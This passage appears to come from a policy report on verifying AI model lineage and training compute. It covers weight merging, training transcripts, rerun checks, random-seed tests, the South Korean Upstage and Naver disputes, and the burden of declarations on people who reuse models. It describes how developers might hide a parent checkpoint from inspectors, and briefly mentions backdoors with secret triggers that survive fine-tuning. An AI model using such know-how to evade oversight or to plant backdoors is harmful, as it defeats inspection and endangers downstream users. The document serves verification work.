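Traces of a merged model's parents can survive further training if the parents are unrelated. In an appendix to their work on recovering model family trees, Horwitz and colleagues took three separately trained image models, named ImageNet, DINO and MAE after their training data or methods, and averaged each pair in equal parts. They then fine-tuned five models from each original and each merge, and compared every descendant of a merge with the average of each original's descendants.

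| Merge | Similarity to ImageNet | Similarity to DINO | Similarity to MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.847 | −0.0002 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

The two true parents always stood out from the third model, so the researchers identified both in every case. But the similarity scores don't show how much each parent contributed. In the first merge, each parent contributed half, yet the ImageNet model scored 0.976 and the other parent 0.192, probably because the ImageNet model's weights are about five times as large overall.

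*Training Leaves Traces* reports similar results for small networks merged with unrelated ones. Its lineage score rose almost in proportion to the reference model's share of the merge. A comparison of singular values, which works well for ordinary fine-tunes, did no better than chance on these merges. Both experiments are easier than the usual case, in which the parents share a base and differ only slightly.

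A developer who hid branch C could blame the leftover mismatch on further training, and the weights alone might not disprove it. An agreement can prevent this by requiring developers to register the merged model and save its file before they train it further. Inspectors could then repeat the merge exactly and check the later training as they would for any fine-tune.

### Merging in the largest models

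*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere used merging to build a commercial language model with 111 billion weights. Separate teams trained specialist models in areas such as code, safety and mathematics, all from one general model. Cohere averaged the specialists after supervised fine-tuning, trained new specialists from the merged model, and averaged those too. A final "polishing" stage repaired faults from merging and trained the model further on human preferences. Cohere chose the proportions by hand and found no significant benefit in more complex merge methods.

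Some of the models Cohere merged were themselves merges. For the code specialist, Cohere averaged two or three runs that differed only in their random seeds. If no training happens between merges, nested averages reduce to a single weighted average. For example, if a model that is 60 per cent X and 40 per cent Y is merged equally with Z, the result is 30 per cent X, 20 per cent Y and 50 per cent Z. An inspector could recover those shares but not the order of the merges. Cohere did train between its merges, so no single weighted sum describes Command A, and an inspector would need the saved file from each stage.

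Developers of large models also still average checkpoints from a single run, which *WSM* (2025) distinguishes from merging separately trained models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the base model chosen for further training was an average of checkpoints over a window of 500 billion tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart. Neither average includes training from outside the run, so neither would count as a merge under the definition suggested earlier.

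By 2026, several large developers had turned to distillation to combine specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training one student on its own answers, with more than ten specialists as teachers. It says this avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five specialists in a similar way because averaging tended to improve one skill at the expense of another. *Model Merging* (2026) considers merging one specialist per task more relevant to open-source models than to frontier ones.

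Weight merging is still attractive, however. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), merging kept 99.0 per cent of the specialists' gains on a model with 8 billion weights, compared with 87.3 per cent on one with 1.7 billion. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) combine merging with distillation by starting the student from a merge of its teachers. The specialists are then parents as well as teachers, but heavy training after the merge hides the evidence of their parentage.

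If the student does not start from a merge, its weights are not a weighted sum of the specialists' weights, so decomposition cannot recover the specialists or their proportions. *AttnDiff* includes FuseLLM, a model that combines three language models through their outputs. Its weights had a similarity of 0.9997 to Llama 2 but only 0.0194 to OpenLLaMA and 0.0000 to MPT, the other two sources. A developer in the three-branch example could combine the branches this way and truthfully declare a single parent, so only a separate entry for teachers would record the other branches. However, distillation takes enough training time to appear in the data centre's register of chip use.

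## Checking a claim that a model was trained from scratch

A developer who enters "random weights" for the seed checkpoint is claiming that the model has no parent. This is the hardest entry on the form to check, because comparing weights can rule out known models as parents but not a checkpoint that no inspector has seen.

Suppose the developer in the three-branch example declares branch A as a root model and registers neither the seed checkpoint nor the other branches. Branch A's declared total falls from 6 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and nothing in the registry matches its weights. To discover the lie, inspectors need evidence of how the developer trained the model.

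### The training transcript

The idea of using such evidence to enforce rules on AI training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal. Developers would keep a transcript of each run, containing:

- the starting weights, or the random seed that generates them
- checkpoints saved at regular intervals, with the optimizer's internal state, which the software needs to resume training
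- the training data, in the order the run used it
- the settings, such as the size of the training steps.

Developers normally also keep logs of the model's error during training, which should fall in a plausible way from one checkpoint to the next.

Shavit adapted the checking method from proof of learning, a 2021 scheme that lets people prove they trained a model they claim to own. The inspector loads a checkpoint from the transcript, repeats the training on the recorded data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the recorded one.

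An arms-control inspector faces a more determined opponent than the owner of a stolen model does. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, but a state might pay twice that cost to produce a convincing fake. However, developers have to commit to a transcript before they know how inspectors will test it, and inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Shavit also proposed that chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory. The developer would need a transcript to explain each record, so training a secret seed checkpoint on monitored chips would leave evidence. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that this logging was one to five years away. It would not reveal a checkpoint trained before it began or on undeclared chips.

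### Rerunning a segment

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a formula for judging whether a rerun matches the transcript:

error = distance between the two end points / average distance moved from the start

Suppose the recorded weights moved 10 units during a segment. If the inspector's rerun ends 0.2 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 2 per cent. If the developer had used different data than it declared, the rerun might end 9 units away, an error of 90 per cent. Inspectors would set a limit between these two values, based on how much reruns differ when the records are accurate.

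If branch A's transcript has 1,000 equal segments, each took 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Rerunning 30 of them takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the run's compute. 1,000 H100 chips could do this in about three and a half days. If the developer invented 10 per cent of the segments, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one invented segment (1 − 0.9^30).

*SciCheck* found roughly the detection rates that this formula predicts, but only on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. It also checked statistics about each training step for signs of cheating. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because the inspector had to train a reference model to judge those statistics. Rerunning the sampled segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but only rerunning caught fabricated runs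 that replayed statistics from genuine training.

### Why reruns differ slightly

An honest rerun rarely produces exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chips divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of chip group the numbers differently. Each training step builds on the one before, so the differences grow. Inspectors must allow for them, and a developer can hide small changes within that allowance.

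Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed these differences in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, getting identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. They computed at higher precision than necessary, rounded the intermediate results and recorded some of the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. The largest model they trained had 117 million weights.

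In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did the same for a language model with 1.6 billion weights and a wider range of hardware. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and generates the same random numbers on every machine. They published the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any step on a single Nvidia or Apple chip and get the same result to the last bit, so an inspector could check the result by comparing hashes.

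This slows computation somewhat. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a speed loss of about 20 per cent in matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, when programmers fixed the order of additions in software for running models. It also reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic, so at least one leading developer considers the slowdown acceptable. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that a deterministic system may repeat its results only on the same kind of machine, in which case inspectors would need matching hardware.

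Exact reruns matter most for catching small changes, such as a few extra training examples. An approximate comparison is enough to tell a trained checkpoint from random weights, because the two differ so much.

### Checking the start of the run

The developer's only false statement about branch A is that its first set of weights was random. Rerunning randomly chosen segments would not expose this, because the developer did train the branch from the seed checkpoint on the recorded data, so every segment reruns correctly.

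*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* anticipates a similar trick, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones and claims that each began with fresh weights. It proposes requiring developers to generate all starting weights with a known program and a short random seed. The inspector runs the program with the declared seed and compares the output with the first checkpoint. The check takes very little computation, and a developer could not realistically find a short seed that generates the weights of a trained model.

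A developer can choose random-looking starting weights that lie close to the intended result, so checking that the weights look random is not enough. Choi and colleagues therefore propose that the developer derive the random seed from hashes of the training data and a 32-bit number of the developer's choice. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data changes both. That makes it very hard to work backwards from a finished model to a plausible training transcript.

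Some later schemes do not address this problem. *Training Witnesses* keeps a signed record of every update and replays some of them. It added at most 19 per cent to training time for a model with 2 billion weights. It assumes that the inspector already has the true starting weights. *OVIG* (2026) also starts from the declared initial checkpoint. Either scheme could help show that branch A came from a particular file, but not how the developer made that file.

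*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes a common solution for runs that start from an existing model, which is to check whether that model has its own proof. With a registry, inspectors could follow these proofs back to a run that started from verified random weights.

A developer who can't lie about the start has to hide the seed checkpoint's training in the middle. For instance, the transcript could begin with a short, genuine run from random weights, then jump to the seed checkpoint and continue with the real training of branch A. One of the 1,000 segments would be false, and rerunning 30 segments chosen at random would have a 3 per cent chance of including it.

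Inspectors can measure the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints without retraining the model, then rerun the training segments with unusually large changes. Choi and colleagues tested this by joining the transcripts of two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, and the jump was obvious.

A developer could disguise the jump by inserting a series of mixtures of the two models, so that each change is small. Choi and colleagues detected this too, because a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable new text. This advantage peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, then fades. The mixtures showed no such peak for the data the developer claimed to have used. Checking this on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute.

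These tests have worked against known tricks on fairly small models, but Choi and colleagues do not claim they would work against every new trick. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows its training data in advance. This matters less for claims about root models, since reinforcement learning normally comes after pre-training.

### Traces of the random starting weights

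Inspectors can also look in the finished model for evidence that it started from the declared random weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's random starting weights leave a faint trace in its behaviour. When an untrained language model was given 10,000 sequences of random tokens, about 20 per cent of the tokens accounted for its next-token choices on 80 per cent of the inputs, and which tokens it favoured depended on the random seed.

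*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces this to the network's activation functions, which treat positive and negative numbers differently. These functions push the internal representations of unrelated inputs in a common direction, and the attention layers strengthen the effect. In an untrained model, the representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.46, compared with about 0.0001 without the layers that contain the activation functions.

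Training hides most of this pattern. Tong and colleagues found that the average correlation between a trained model's preferences and those of its untrained version was only about 0.006, though this was still higher than for random data. Their test finds the outputs that both models score lowest on average, then checks whether the two models' scores for those outputs rise and fall together across random inputs. The p-value is the probability of agreement this strong arising by chance, and they count a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

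| Models compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Trained models and their own starting weights (four pairs) | 4 × 10^−10 to 6 × 10^−4 |
| Trained models and starting weights from other seeds (four pairs) | 0.035 to 0.43 |
| Llama 2 and CodeLlama | 0.002 |

The test got all eight seed comparisons right, but the models compared had only 12 layers and had trained on about 10 billion tokens. CodeLlama had trained on 500 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, but it was compared with the finished Llama 2, not with its random starting weights. The results therefore do not show that inspectors could recognise the starting weights of a large commercial model.

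Tong and colleagues also tried the test on a benchmark of 58 models. It ranked a true descendant above an unrelated model 99.2 per cent of the time, about the same as layer spread's 99.5 per cent. But it could also distinguish models that differ only in their random seed, which layer spread and the other methods they tried could not.

For branch A, the test would catch a developer who declared an unrelated random seed. But the developer could declare the seed that the hidden checkpoint started from. Branch A inherits the trace of those starting weights through the checkpoint, so it would probably pass, even though the declaration leaves out 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The test can support a claim about where training began, but inspectors still need the transcript to find out what training followed.

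The developer must also commit to the seed before training. Otherwise it could try unrelated seeds until one matched by chance. At a threshold of 0.01, that would take about 100 attempts on average.

### The accusation against Upstage

South Korea has provided the fullest public test of claims that a model was trained from scratch. In 2025 its government started a contest to develop a national AI model, with subsidies for computing, data and researchers. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the government selected five teams that August and planned to eliminate some about every six months. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which ran the contest, did not accept fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

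On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a start-up called Psionic AI, accused Upstage, one of the teams, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the main evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity in some of the normalization parameters, the scaling factors a network applies between its larger tables of weights.

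The figure is normal for unrelated models, even though it looks like strong evidence against the claim. Scaling factors typically start at 1, and many remain positive and fairly close to each other after training, so cosine similarity mostly measures the average that the two models' factors share. For example, if two independent lists each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the products of matching entries average 1 × 1 = 1, and the squares in each list average 1 + 0.2², or 1.04. The cosine similarity is therefore about 1 / 1.04, or 0.96.

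This also works with four invented factors per model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factors | 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Difference from the average | 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 |

The models' factors vary in unrelated ways, but this shows only after subtracting the average. A standard deviation of about 0.18 would give Ko's figure of 96.8 per cent. The weights in a network's large tables average about zero, so a high cosine there is much better evidence of descent. Ko could also have compared GLM-4.5-Air with several models known to be independent, which would have shown what score to expect by chance.

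Upstage responded on 2 January with a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, and about 2,000 people watched the live stream at once, according to Digital Today. Kim argued that normalization parameters are similar in most language models, and said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar's tokenizer (41 per cent) also appeared in the other model's tokenizer. Tokenizers from one family usually share more than 70 per cent of their entries.

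One of Kim's arguments was weak. Kim said that because the disputed parameters make up about 0.0004 per cent of the model, the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. The small share means only that Ko's figure didn't cover the rest. Comparing the large tables directly would have been a better answer.

Ko apologised on 3 January and admitted making the accusation before checking it further. The dispute had lasted three days, whereas the one over Huawei's Pangu model remained unresolved. Upstage could respond quickly because it had kept its records and was willing to show them. But neither newspaper mentions anyone rerunning a segment of training or regenerating the starting weights. The briefing convincingly answered a weak accusation, but inspectors who suspected that a model was secretly built from another would need to run both checks.

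### Naver's vision encoder

The case of Naver Cloud, another of the five teams, depended on what "from scratch" meant. Naver acknowledged that one of its models used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026). An analysis found a cosine similarity of 99.5 per cent between the encoder's weights and Qwen's.

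On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at a briefing that a team had to initialize its model's weights and then train them itself. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) has a translation of the questions and answers. Ryu said that, according to Naver's own technical report, the company had used existing weights unchanged in its video and audio encoders. Teams could use open-source work, but not by "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

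Naver had a reasonable defence. It said it had developed the core of its model entirely itself and compared the encoder to an "optic nerve" that passes images to the model. It also said it had its own vision technology but had chosen Qwen's encoder for compatibility and efficiency. Digital Today (2026) adds that the dispute over the vision encoder concerned a 32-billion-weight model, which Naver had presented alongside its main entry, a different model with 8 billion weights. Naver also told the ministry that the encoder was only a small part of its system. Ryu said the ministry did not consider this explanation because it came after the evaluation had ended.

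The rules were also unclear. The ministry's July 2025 guidelines required teams to design and pre-train their models in South Korea, but AJP reports that they did not explicitly require development from scratch without any outside components. The day before the announcement, the ministry still declined to say whether the guidelines required this. Kan and colleagues report that the ministry decided only after the teams had submitted their models that even auxiliary parts had to start from fresh weights. They say that Naver would have advanced without that decision, because another team, NC AI, had the lowest score.

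In the ministry's defence, Naver had not asked about the encoder beforehand, according to Ryu, and a team in a contest for national independence in AI might have foreseen the objection. But the written rule clearly excluded only models fine-tuned from a foreign one. Whether it also excluded a borrowed part was open to interpretation, and Naver learned the answer too late to replace the encoder.

Ryu said that developers commonly use external encoders and that the problem was Naver's use of the weights without updating them. This suggests that further training might have made the encoder acceptable, although its weights would still have come from Qwen. Inven Global quotes Ryu as promising more specific standards, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

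The encoder may not have been frozen. An exact copy of Qwen's encoder should score 100 per cent, but Naver's scored 99.5, and Digital Today describes the weights as fine-tuned. The analysis may have used a slightly different version of Qwen, or someone may have trained the encoder a little. Comparing hashes with the exact Qwen release would have shown whether Naver had used the file unchanged.

If a lineage declaration had listed the Qwen encoder as a parent, an authority could have added the encoder's training compute to the total without deciding whether a model with one borrowed part still counted as trained from scratch.

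## Costs to people who reuse models

Naver is a large company with its own engineers and lawyers, but many who build on existing models are hobbyists, students or small firms that download a finished model and adapt it in an afternoon. A reporting rule written for the developer in the three-branch example could also apply to them.

### Who builds on existing models

The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. It passed 3 million by December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Of these models, 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5 per cent of the repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

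*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's share fell from about 70 to 37 per cent. Individuals and small groups mostly quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Over 30 per cent of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face, though an account doesn't prove that a company reuses models. Scientists use open models in areas such as protein folding and drug discovery. Governments can fine-tune open models on local data and run them on domestic hardware.

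华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in those seven months were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. Fine-tuning is the most common kind of reuse by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21 per cent of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16 per cent to those made by continued pre-training and 4 per cent to quantized copies.

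*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models and found 191,072 fine-tuning links. Its counts of longer chains imply that about 21 per cent of these fine-tunes had a documented grandparent and 6 per cent a great-grandparent. A few lines ran to nearly 40 generations. One typical family starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. The base has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies, and only two of the children have descendants.

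Merges are much rarer. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, examined 908,449 models with a recorded parent or child and found that 28,392 (3.1 per cent) combined several lines of descent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Adapters have spread quickly, from about half the models derived from the early Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the large majority of those derived from newer models such as Flux and Llama 3.

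These totals depend heavily on who counts and how. Constellation Research reported that in August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and that the number was growing by 180 to 210 a day. The same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were over 300,000. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 dataset of 1.86 million models with 3.02 million links between them. The dataset presumably counts some links more than once, since most models name no parent. An authority would have to settle on one definition before it could estimate how many declarations to expect.

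### What declarations would cost

The most obvious burden is paperwork. The form proposed earlier has six fields, and a hobbyist might need half an hour to find the hashes and estimate the compute. That figure is a guess, because nobody seems to have timed such a task. If everyone who added a model to Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026 had filled in the form at that rate, the 530,000 forms would have taken 265,000 hours, about a year's work for 150 people. People who reuse models write little documentation when it is voluntary. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that around 30 per cent of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

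Tracing a model's ancestors can take far longer than filling in the form proposed earlier, which asks only for immediate parents. Han and colleagues describe a merge called NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, whose card lists three parents. They found 19 ancestors behind those three. The person who made the merge would list only the three parents on the form, but a rule that required the full ancestry would also make them do the tracing that everyone before them had skipped.

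Software can do part of this work. The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir runs on a laptop without a graphics chip and compares a model with 37 well-known base models. A hobbyist could use it to learn that a download descends from Mistral, but not to identify the obscure fine-tunes in between, because they aren't in its database.

Reusers might also have to answer for other people's mistakes. Suppose a student builds on branch A, whose developer registered it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP but left out the seed checkpoint. The student copies that figure in good faith and files a total that is too low by a third. There is little evidence on how often anyone would face consequences for such an error. Researchers have found many licence conflicts that pass from parent to child models, but they detected these automatically, and Han and colleagues warn that their own findings are not legal judgments. An agreement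 could avoid most of the problem by making reusers responsible only for what they know first-hand, namely which file they started from and what they did to it.

Anonymity matters mostly to individuals, who can publish on Hugging Face under an account name. An authority can enforce a declaration only if it can be traced to a real person. The field for the place of training is also awkward for hobbyists, who may train models on a computer at home. It is unknown how many people would stop publishing if they had to give their names. Hugging Face or a similar site could file declarations for them and disclose their identities only if inspectors had a specific reason to ask.

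Companies worry about revealing trade secrets. Rivals can learn from a parent model's name which base model a company found best, and from the compute figure roughly how much it spent on improving that model. There is no good estimate of what that information is worth. Cursor published its comparison of possible base models in the month it launched Composer 2, so it can't have considered the choice a very valuable secret. Anthropic's redactions, which concerned its own research methods, suggest that companies will resist disclosing merge recipes and training plans more than a parent's name.

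A foreign parent model can also embarrass a developer. The clearest case is Naver, which lost its place in the South Korean contest over a Chinese encoder, although that contest was meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI and so is not typical of the market. Rakuten and Cursor both failed to mention Chinese parents at launch and have not fully explained why. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly look for commercially deployable alternatives to Chinese models. Yet by its count Chinese models received 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year, so their origin evidently does not put many users off. Cursor was open about the Chinese base of its next model, so the embarrassment may come more from being found out than from having a Chinese parent.

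### What reusers would gain

Anyone who builds on a model has to follow its licence, so they need to know where the model came from. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence terms, which forbid certain uses. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences have no such restrictions on use. If someone fine-tunes Gemma and labels the result "MIT", a company that builds a product on it could break Google's terms without knowing.

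Han and colleagues measured how often this kind of information disappears by comparing the licence labels of parent and child models for each type of reuse. "Licence drift" here means that a permissive licence replaced a restrictive one.

| Type of reuse | Parents without a licence | Children without a licence | Links with licence drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tune | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
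| Quantization | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
| Merge | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |

People who make adapters and merges mostly forget to include a licence, while those who fine-tune models are more likely to list the wrong one. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have spent money and private data on fine-tuning see the result as entirely their own. For 13.2 per cent of the models the researchers examined, developers had not carried over restrictive terms from an ancestor model.

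Laufer and colleagues found that the licences differed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs. Some of these changes were harmless, such as from one permissive licence to another, but most went from restrictive licences to looser ones. Restrictions appear to be lost more often when models go into products. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed models into software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that 35.5 per cent of these moves dropped restrictive clauses. Their prototype checker could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications.

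No checker can account for an undeclared parent. The studies by Laufer and Han and their colleagues cover only declared links, so they miss conflicts with undeclared ancestors. The whole chain matters because a company that checked only the label of NeuralLLaMa, a merged model, might never find out that at least one of the model's 19 ancestors forbids commercial use. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of earlier models and datasets beside a model's own and warn users when they conflict. A registry of parents would supply the links needed for these warnings.

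Credit is a smaller benefit, but it matters to people who work unpaid. A hobbyist whose fine-tune goes into a popular merge may get no acknowledgement beyond a line in the merge's list of parents. Merges can reach many users. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had on average 30 per cent more influence than comparable unmerged ones, measured by downloads of their descendants. Large developers also care about credit, and Alibaba has advertised how many derivatives its models have.

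Reusers would also benefit from warnings about defective parent models. An attacker can train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger. Han and colleagues cite research showing that such a backdoor can survive when someone adapts the model for another purpose. If IBM found a serious fault in Granite 3.1, it could use the declared links to notify the makers of all 146 documented descendants. Some descendants might not have inherited the fault, but their makers would know to test for it. Anyone who had built on Granite without declaring it would not be notified. Those who had declared it could stay anonymous, because Hugging Face can pass a message to an account without revealing who owns it.

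### How a cheap model inherits a large total

Few models take a lot of compute to train, but each of them can have thousands of descendants that take little. Suppose the developer in the three-branch example publishes the seed checkpoint, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. This takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^7, or 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about four hours on one H100 chip. The checkpoint took over 300,000 times as much. The counting rule adds all of the checkpoint's compute to the hobbyist's model, giving it a cumulative total of just over 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

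The total training compute in a model's lineage is the right measure for deciding whether the model is legal, but a bad one for deciding who has to file a declaration. If a checkpoint is above the filing threshold, anyone who merely quantizes it would have to file too. Counting only the compute of the latest step would exempt merged models, because merging itself takes little compute. Measuring how much training the new model contains that its closest parent lacked avoids both problems.

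| Model | Compute of this step (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Training its closest parent lacked (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Quantized copy | none | 2 × 10^24 | none |
| Merge of two such fine-tunes | almost none | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Merge of branches A and B | almost none | 10 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

A reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would require every developer in the table to file if it applied to cumulative compute, but none of them if it applied to the compute of the latest step. Under the last measure, only the developer who merges branches A and B, which is the merge the agreement is concerned with, would have to file.

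A hobbyist would rarely have to calculate anything. If developers have registered every model with more than 10^22 FLOP of new training, someone who merges two unregistered fine-tunes of the same base can presume that the result is exempt. This presumption doesn't cover merges of two registered branches, even those done on a home computer. That exception should affect few people, since only about 3 per cent of models with documented relatives are merges of several lines, and most of those probably combine light fine-tunes.

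### Limiting the burden, and what each limit lets through

The European Union's one-third rule is also based on the compute a modifier adds, but as a share of the original model's. It spares hobbyists just as well. As a reporting threshold for an agreement, however, it would allow larger unreported additions to larger models, where strict reporting is most needed. A developer could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 and exceed a limit of 10^25 without having to report it, because the addition is only 22 per cent of the original.

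A fixed threshold of 10^22 FLOP closes that gap but leaves another. A developer could split 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training into a little over 200 successive steps, each below the threshold, and publish each result as a separate model under a different account. The rule should therefore count all training since the last registered ancestor, so that the second or third account in the series would have to file. Occasionally this would also require an innocent person to file because their small addition took the total past the threshold, and for them the form should be short.

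Anyone can download and test the weights of an open-source release, which is a reasonable argument for exempting such releases, and the exemption would be popular. But it would also cover some of the most expensive models in the world. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new open model from a Chinese laboratory each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 华尔街见闻. A developer could also publish branches A, B and C, each exempt, and have a cooperative outsider merge them. "Open source" is also hard to define for this purpose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. A strict exemption would therefore cover none of the sixteen, while a loose one would cover any developer willing to post a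 file. A safer rule would exempt open releases from fees and from questions about merge recipes, but still require developers to report the parent models' hashes and the compute used.

Automatic metadata would save the most work. Training software already tracks which file it loaded and how long it ran, and it could write both into a declaration that the user only has to approve. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, can now describe an AI model's whole supply chain, but no tool fills them in automatically. Such tools would also have to record the right information, since more than half of adapters have no licence label even though automatic card-writing is common among them. Automation would not prevent deliberate evasion, because anyone can rename the parent file before loading it or edit the record afterwards.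 It would mainly reduce careless omissions, so any that remained would deserve more suspicion.

Some honest reusers will not know their model's ancestry, and the form should let them say so. Otherwise they will guess, or leave the model unpublished. Bin Adil and Aamir take a similar view, and their tool flags a repository only if the weights contradict a claim made there, never because the parent field is empty. The danger is that everyone with something to hide will write "unknown". An authority could accept that answer only for models that someone else made, and only with the hash of the file the reuser downloaded, since reusers can be expected to know which file they started from. Large developers should face a stricter rule. They can afford to have the weights of a model of unknown origin compared with known models before building on it, and the authority can assume a high compute figure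 until they have done so.

The simplest way to protect small reusers is to put duties only on organisations that use a lot of compute, so that hobbyists would file nothing. Those organisations train the expensive branches, and there are few enough of them for inspectors to visit. Merges are again the weak point, because a large developer could declare its branches properly, give the files to a small contractor and buy back the combined model, and the contractor would owe no report. An agreement could make large developers responsible for merges that they commission, pay for or use, whoever does the averaging. This would not cover merges by independent outsiders, who would have to report only if they combined registered branches.
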